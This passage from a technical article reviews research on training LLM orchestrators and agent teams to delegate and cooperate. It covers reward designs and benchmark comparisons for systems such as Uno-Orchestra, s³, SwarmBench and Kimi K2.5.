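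The different results for Puppeteer and Kimi partly reflect how their designers count computation. In the earlier example, a penalty on all work would apply to 34 steps, while Moonshot's measure counts only 15. With a penalty on all work, each additional agent has to improve the result enough to offset the penalty for its steps, whereas an extra sub-agent adds nothing to Moonshot's count if it finishes before the slowest one. The amount of delegation an orchestrator learns therefore does not directly measure how much the task needs.

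#### Learning when to delegate

In Uno-Orchestra, a model with seven billion parameters either answers a question directly or divides it into parts and assigns each part to one of nine frozen commercial models. A correct answer receives a reward between 0.9 and 1, depending on cost. A wrong answer can still receive up to 0.1 for a well-formed plan. Cui and colleagues also add small rewards for individual turns, but none of these rewards is given simply for using more workers.

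Before reinforcement learning, the orchestrator was trained to imitate 61,201 successful runs by a stronger orchestrator. Imitation raised its average accuracy over 13 benchmarks from 48.1% to 61.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 77.0%. Reinforcement learning also cut the average cost per question from about 17 cents to 10. So an orchestrator can learn from results to delegate more selectively, once demonstrations have taught it the basic procedure. The comparison of training stages does not include a version that skipped imitation.

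Cui and colleagues also hid the names of the worker models during training and shuffled their labels between episodes. When they trained a version without this precaution, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point in each subject area, but the cost per question increased from 16 to 82 cents. They conclude that the orchestrator uses familiar names as a shortcut instead of learning which worker suits each part. A controller may therefore strongly prefer one sub-policy without gaining much from it, so a strong preference does not show that the controller's choices matter.

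#### Organisation without an orchestrator

Of these systems, s³ leaves the most to training. Several copies of one model work at the same time, each on its own copy of the task, and can send one another messages. They have no assigned leader or roles. The whole team receives the reward

R = S(1 − 0.25u)

where S is 1 if at least one agent finds the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and u is the share of the team's text allowance that it used. A team that succeeds with half its allowance earns 0.875.

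In one task, each of four agents received a private number, and the team had to list all four in order. The prompt explained the task and included examples of messages, but the model had no demonstrations to imitate. Early in training, about half of the teams included an agent that never sent its number. By the end, in about 80% of teams, every agent sent its number to all the others exactly once, and the success rate reached 93%.

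The shared reward was essential here. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, more and more agents waited for the others' numbers and never sent their own, and the success rate was 13%. Sending a number helps only the other agents, so an agent that learns from its own success gets no direct reward for sending one.

All the agents sent about equally many messages, and no leader emerged to collect the numbers. Task reward produced a clear way of working together, but not a hierarchy. This is unsurprising in such a simple task, where one message from each agent gives everyone the full list.

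The second task was to find an exit in a branching maze, which a single agent could also do. The team had no significant advantage over independent copies unless the model had first learned from demonstrations. After training with both demonstrations and reinforcement learning, agents used messages to divide up the branches. Teams that trained without messages succeeded 19 percentage points less often.

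*S3* also compares its team with the same number of independent agents, a comparison missing from Moonshot's results. If one agent finds the exit 30% of the time, at least one of four independent agents finds it 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of the time, so a team of four has to beat 76% to show that cooperation helps. A team of six beat six independently trained copies by about seven percentage points. The models were small, though, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and each version had only one training run.

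### Parallel work that saves little time

Running more sub-agents at once does not guarantee a faster result. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) compared ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, with the same software and the same pool of sub-agents. The orchestrators could not use tools or answer by themselves, which made serial collapse impossible. Because they had to delegate, the benchmark measures how well a model delegates but not whether it would choose to.

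Gao and colleagues measured the average number of sub-agents running at once and how much time parallel work saved compared with running everything in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time with slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The researchers attribute such differences to how the orchestrator arranges the work, since sub-agents can repeat one another's work or spend time waiting.

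A rising number of sub-agents is weak evidence that a learned orchestrator has developed useful hierarchy. Moonshot's step limit favours shorter critical paths, but elapsed time also depends on how long each step takes, and a short path does not ensure a correct answer.

K2.5 was also less accurate than several models without a published method for training delegation, even on tasks similar to those Moonshot used in training:

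| Orchestrator | Batch downloads | Wide search | Average of all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.8 | 38.7 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.5 | 30.4 | 40.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.5 | 12.1 | 32.8 |

Moonshot's model did better at finding the causes of software failures and in a treasure-hunting game, where it came second to GPT-5.4. Its poor results elsewhere may mean its skill at delegating depends on the tools and sub-agents it trained with. In SwarmBench, it had to direct unfamiliar models, and the software hid part of each task from it. But the models being compared also differ in general ability, and each task has only 50 examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Moonshot's training.

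### What laboratories have disclosed since

Moonshot's next version, Kimi K2.6, can direct up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps, compared with 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps for K2.5. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work up to early May 2026, gives these figures. They don't show how the system learned to delegate.

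Avalon-M1, another 2026 system, trains its agents together on a collective reward. According to *S3*, its designers built in a "CEO" agent that hires specialists and organises their work. The agents can learn to perform these roles well, but the central controller did not emerge from training.

Among the 84 works in the survey, Zhang found no method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. Puppeteer comes close, because its penalty on computation trains it when to pick the agent that ends the task. Most orchestrators leave this decision to a model's existing abilities or to fixed limits. This matters because learning when to stop has been one of the main causes of collapse in research on options.

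OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run sub-agents in parallel. Zhang reports that the companies have published how these products work but not whether they used reinforcement learning to train the models to coordinate. If one of the models delegates well, an outside observer cannot tell whether it learned this from task reward, demonstrations or written instructions.
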